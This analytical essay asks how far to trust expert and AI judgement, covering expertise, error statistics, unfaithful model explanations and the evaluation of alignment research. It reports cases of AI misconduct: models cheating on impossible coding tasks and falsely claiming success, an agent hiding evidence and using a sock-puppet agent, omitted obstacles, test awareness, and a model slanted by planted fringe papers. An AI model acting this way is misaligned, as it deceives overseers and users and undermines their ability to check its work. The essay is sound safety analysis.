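Nurses in intensive care units for newborns met both conditions. They could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified the cues they used, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

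Stock traders don't have a regular enough environment, because any public information that could predict a share's price will already have changed it. Long-term political forecasters have the same problem. In Philip Tetlock's study of their predictions, highly educated experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

Feedback can also be misleading. An early twentieth-century doctor often sensed that patients were about to develop typhoid, and felt their tongues to confirm it. His predictions came true because he did not wash his hands between patients and was infecting them himself. A model that learns from people's ratings could go wrong in a similar way. If raters are more likely to mark an answer as correct when it sounds confident, the confident tone will itself raise the ratings that seem to justify it.

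Where valid cues exist, a machine may use them more consistently than the expert it learned from. In a 1970 study that Kahneman and Klein describe, 29 clinicians judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg built a simple statistical model of each clinician's judgements, then tested the clinicians and the models on new cases. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on, apparently because people judge the same evidence differently on different days.

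The table applies both conditions to people and machines.

| Question | Are there valid cues? | Feedback for people | Feedback for a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is winning this game of Go? | Yes | One result per game | Millions of games against itself |
| Will this burning building collapse? | Yes | Years of attending fires | Little, unless crews record what they notice |
| Which of two AI methods will score higher? | Some | The experiments they run or read about | Thousands of past comparisons |
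| Who will govern the country in 20 years? | Hardly any | Rare and late | Rare and late |
| How much do people owe to generations not yet born? | Nobody agrees on what would count | Other people's agreement or disagreement | Raters' approval or disapproval |

People do no better than machines on the last two questions. A philosopher who has thought about future generations for thirty years has argued about them many times but has never found out whether she was right. Her intuitions may still be better than a model's, but these two conditions give no reason to think so.

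Kahneman and Klein also found that professionals tend to have expertise in some tasks but not others. For example, auditors may be good at judging accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Models can be at least as uneven. The small models that learned to pick the better of two ideas in language research did no better than chance on ideas about molecules. So it makes more sense to ask whether a system deserves trust on a certain kind of question than in general.

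### Knowing when not to answer

People can't tell by introspection which of their intuitions come from skill. Kahneman once assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, and felt he knew each one well enough to predict their performance. Results from the training school showed his predictions were almost worthless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. He and Klein concluded that confidence often depends on how consistent the available information is, rather than on how good it is. They recommend judging an intuition by the environment and the expert's history of learning about it, not by how sure the expert feels.

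Part of expertise is noticing that a case is unfamiliar. In a paper summarised in Cardiff Metropolitan University's *New research identifies fundamental weaknesses in AI language models* (2026), Thorne and Collins, with two colleagues, argue that language models lack this ability. Children develop what they call a "classroom sensibility" by learning at school when evidence is sufficient and when to admit that they don't know. They argue that models instead have a "response imperative", a tendency to produce an answer whether or not they have a reliable basis for one.

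This fairly describes many models, but the reason may have more to do with how developers score answers than with the lack of a childhood. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses c points, and "I don't know" earns nothing. A system with probability p of being right can expect p − c(1 − p) points from answering, so it should answer only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). If wrong answers lose no points, it should always guess. If they lose 3 points, it should answer only when its chance of being right is above 75 per cent. Software can withhold answers, as the call-centre assistant did when it had too little training data to make a suggestion.

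But this scoring works only if someone can identify the wrong answers. For open questions in ethics, developers have to hope that the caution a system learned on checkable questions will carry over.

### What 300 right answers prove

Suppose experts have checked 300 of a system's answers and found no errors. If the system's error rate is 1 per cent and its errors are independent, the chance of this is 0.99^300, or about 4.9 per cent. A higher error rate would make it even less likely, so the experts can say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below about 1 per cent.

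In general, if all n answers are right, the limit is about 3/n, which is about 10 per cent for 30 answers and about 0.1 per cent for 3,000. One mistake among the 300 would raise the limit from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent.

The calculation treats the 300 questions as a random sample of the questions people want answered. An organisation could get such a sample for mathematical proofs by picking 300 at random and checking them. But questions that nobody can check cannot be in the sample, so the system could get half of them wrong and still have a perfect record.

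Training gives a reason to expect a difference. Developers reward right answers when they can check them, but otherwise they usually reward answers that people or other models approve of. A system might therefore learn to look for the right answer, or for whatever answer its graders will accept. On questions where graders always know the right answer, both habits produce the same 300 answers, so a perfect record doesn't show which one the system learned. The habits would lead to different answers only where graders can be wrong.

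A system may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In a lecture reported in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said that AI systems can become aware that they are being tested, and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants. Results from tests that a system recognised are therefore weaker evidence of how it behaves the rest of the time.

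Developers can get some evidence about the transfer by using questions that the grader can't check but someone else can. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith gives the example of a person who can mark physics problems at levels one and two of difficulty, but not three. She can train a model only on level one and test it on level two. If it does well, she has some reason to trust it at level three. He also suggests withholding recent string theory results from a model's training, then testing whether physicists from other specialties can use the model to reproduce them.

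Success in such tests would be better evidence than another 300 answers to familiar questions, because it would show that the model stays accurate when the person using it can't follow the work. But somebody already knew the answers to the test questions, and the model's training may have prepared it better for questions of that kind than for open ones.

### Skills the machine can't describe

A reader who can't check an answer may ask the system how it reached it, but machines can have tacit knowledge too. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how a Claude model added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum while another worked out that its last digit must be 5, and together they produced 95. When researchers asked the model how it had done this, it described the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

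The model had learned to add by practice and to explain addition from people's written explanations. Nothing had required the two to match, so it was probably not lying. The Dreyfus brothers thought human experts' explanations of their skills also often failed to match how they used them. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, note that it is still unclear whether the reasoning that models give to users is faithful to how they produce their answers. They define trust as users' willingness to adopt a system and believe its conclusions, and an inaccurate explanation can increase that willingness as easily as an accurate one.

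An explanation can still be useful as an argument. Anyone can verify that carrying the 1 gives 95, however the model reached that answer. If a reader can follow and test a model's argument about future generations, she doesn't need to know whether it describes the model's internal workings. This matters when she can't judge the argument and is relying on it as a sign that the model reasoned carefully.

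*True human-level AI may be forever out of reach* quotes Denning, who thinks people and machines cannot read each other's tacit knowledge and calls the divide "uncrossable". But an experiment with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess by playing against itself, suggests that people can learn some of a machine's tacit knowledge. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for concepts in AlphaZero's network, meaning patterns of internal activity that separated the lines of play it preferred from those it rejected. They kept the concepts that they could teach to another network and that seemed to be missing from human games. They then gave four chess grandmasters positions that illustrated these concepts and showed them AlphaZero's moves. All four did better on new positions illustrating the same concepts than they had before seeing those moves.

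Only four grandmasters took part, and some of their improvement may have come from practice with unusual positions. Even so, they seem to have learned something that no person had taught AlphaZero and that AlphaZero could not put into words. They learned it mostly from examples, as Polanyi's medical students learned to read X-rays. Denning's claim is therefore too strong, although researchers can interpret only a small part of what a large network has learned.

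The experiment also depended on having a way to check the concepts. AlphaZero's were worth learning because the program wins at chess. If researchers extracted an unfamiliar concept from a model's judgements about ethics, it might be an insight that philosophers had missed or a prejudice absorbed from the model's training data, and the researchers would have no test like winning at chess to tell which it was.

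### Mistakes, flattery and lies

A system may give a wrong answer because it made a mistake or because it was pursuing a goal other than accuracy. These problems need different remedies. A second opinion will often catch a mistake if it comes from a source prone to different ones. A second opinion is less useful when the system tailors its wrong answers to whoever is checking.

Training can produce such errors without anyone intending it. Christiano helped develop the technique of training models on people's ratings of their answers. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Christiano and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton now consider it a temporary fix, because it rewards a model for getting a high score rather than for wanting to help. Hinton pointed out that a system can produce answers people like without pursuing the goals they intended.

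Training a model on reviewers' verdicts could make the answers they accept less reliable, even as the model makes fewer mistakes. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and reviewers catch 90 of the errors. They accept 910 answers, of which 10, or 1.1 per cent, are wrong. After training on the reviewers' verdicts, the model makes only 30 errors, but nearly all are of kinds that reviewers miss, so they catch only 3. They now accept 997 answers, of which 27, or 2.7 per cent, are wrong, more than twice the earlier rate.

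Some failures look more like dishonesty. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites developers' own tests with impossible coding tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29 per cent of the time. As with an open question, the honest response to an impossible task may be to report failure.

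Christiano gave a more elaborate example from a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which a Claude agent posted malicious code to a public website. When the project's maintainer stood in its way, the agent hid evidence of what it had done. It also set up a second agent, which posed as an ordinary user and argued that the request was reasonable, so the apparent second opinion came from the same source as the first.

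Omissions are harder to classify. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that these models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than an earlier model. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding agent substantially reduced these omissions, so the models could evidently report the obstacles. They may have learned that users prefer a clean result, or they may not have treated the obstacles as worth mentioning. Either way, a reader would think the work was more complete than it was. When nobody can check an answer directly, an account of what went wrong while producing it is some of the best evidence of how much to trust it.

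### Ten fringe papers

People can also slant a model deliberately, and its users may not be able to tell. Collins and colleagues built two versions of ChatGPT, each with ten papers from viXra, a website that hosts physics papers outside the mainstream. One set was about gravitational waves and the other was about the fine structure constant, a number close to 1/137 that sets the strength of electromagnetic forces and that no accepted theory predicts. The researchers uploaded the papers without retraining the model, and instructed it to treat them as authoritative, not to compare them with mainstream work, and not to give references that led back to viXra. Choosing the papers took about ten hours for each topic.

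Two physicists marked the answers out of 10 for correctness. On gravitational waves, ordinary ChatGPT scored between 6 and 10 on every question, while the altered version scored between 0 and 2. The altered version's answers described gravitational waves as real, for example, but not as ripples in spacetime. Answers from the altered version for the fine structure constant presented the number as derivable from the best way to pack spheres. The answers from both altered versions had the fluent style of an expert.

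The team members who were not physicists reported that they could not have found the errors without the physicists' help. The team did not test other readers, so nobody knows how many would have been fooled. The full answers about the fine structure constant also included author names and dates, which a suspicious reader could have looked up.

The experiment shows that fluency is almost no evidence of accuracy, and that one person can, with a small amount of work, change the answers that everyone using that version of a model receives. It doesn't show that models are poor judges of physics, because the altered models were following instructions. A user could have protected herself by asking the ordinary model the same question, since it gave broadly correct answers. This check works for settled physics, but on an open question two models may disagree when both answers are reasonable, or agree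 because they learned the same mistake from the same texts.

### Alignment research as a worked case

AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend, raises all these problems. Some researchers hope to hand much of this work to AI systems, which would help determine whether their successors are safe. Carlsmith sorts alignment research by how people evaluate it.

| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Example |
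|---|---|---|
| "Number-go-up" | A measured score improves | Reducing how often a model flatters its users |
| Normal science | Experiments, new predictions and mathematical checks | Finding that a model trained on insecure code also misbehaves elsewhere |
| Conceptual research | Thinking and arguing | Working out an overall strategy for building safe superintelligence |

Carlsmith classifies research by how people can test it, regardless of how much imagination it required. He counts Einstein's theory of relativity, a great conceptual advance, as normal science because experiments could confirm its predictions. He thinks people have a good record of judging normal science and a much weaker one in fields such as philosophy and forecasting the distant future, where disagreements last a very long time.

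When people can't judge a piece of work directly, they can look at what produced it. Carlsmith describes a detective who believes Bob's alibi because it is so detailed and consistent that Bob could hardly have invented it. If Bob were a superintelligence, he could have invented it easily, so the alibi would be much weaker evidence. A detailed and consistent safety argument likewise becomes less convincing as its author becomes more capable, unless people have separate evidence of the author's honesty.

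Carlsmith is still fairly optimistic. He thinks AI systems could do large amounts of experimental alignment research, which people can evaluate reasonably well. Much of this research could test ways to judge conceptual work, such as having two AIs debate in front of a person who doesn't know the answer. The results would help people decide how far to trust conceptual work they can't check.

In a LessWrong comment on *Can we safely automate alignment research*, one reader objected that normal science depends on conceptual work too. The reader had looked up how quickly the brain reabsorbs certain chemicals and found very different figures. More measurements alone would not have explained the differences. Carlsmith agreed that someone must interpret results, but replied that experiments keep correcting the interpretation.

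Bowkis and colleagues at the AI Security Institute make a more damaging reply, arguing that experimental alignment research depends on judgements that people get systematically wrong and that experiments may not correct in time. Researchers cannot safely give a dangerous model the chance to do serious harm and watch what it does, so they use substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and must judge how much these reveal about behaviour that matters. In most of science, later work exposes such misjudgements, as when physicists gave up the idea that light travels through an invisible "aether". In alignment, people might discover the mistake only after releasing the model.

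Combining many results is also difficult, because the studies may share a flaw. Suppose that each of ten studies would clear a safe model 90 per cent of the time and a dangerous one 30 per cent of the time, and that a reader initially puts the chance of danger at 10 per cent. If all ten clear the model and their errors are independent, the chance of danger falls to about one in 530,000. Now suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that all ten share a flaw that makes them clear any model. The same ten results then lower the chance of danger only to about one in 70. Studies by copies of one AI system are especially likely to share flaws.

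An AI's work may contain mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that saves a test for deception in a file called "scheming_test.py", whose name the model being tested can see. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake.

This reply seems right about the final judgement that a model is safe, which no single experiment can settle. But it doesn't refute the narrower part of Carlsmith's plan, because experiments on debate or honesty can still show that a method fails. Carlsmith accepts that making a case for safety is partly conceptual work. The remaining dispute is whether people can do enough of that work themselves before they have to rely on AI systems for it.

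Companies already have to make such judgements. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concludes that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour that the company has not noticed is "very unlikely". It gives four supporting claims, two that such misalignment is "unlikely" and two that it is only "somewhat unlikely". Together they could justify the stronger conclusion, but only to the extent that they would not all fail for the same reason. They might all fail if models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, a possibility the company lists among the report's limitations.

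In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause it, rather than because training or safeguards had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication of their review, although it required no redactions. The internal version included examples, missing from the public one, that led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

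If we trust a system because it is too weak to cause a catastrophe, that trust becomes less justified as the system improves. Its weakness also gives us no reason to believe what it says, because a weak model can still give slanted answers about ethics or physics.

Two weeks later, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which was based on much more of Anthropic's private data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated AI research. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that outside reviewers can yet verify safety claims the way auditors verify accounts. She writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a system would try to undermine human control, and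 that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on the existing tests.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest an experiment that would replace some of this guesswork with a measurement. One team would have an AI agent hide errors in research papers, and another team, with AI help, would try to find them. If the second team found all of 300 hidden errors, its chance of missing any given error would probably be below 1 per cent, at least for the kinds of error the first team hid.
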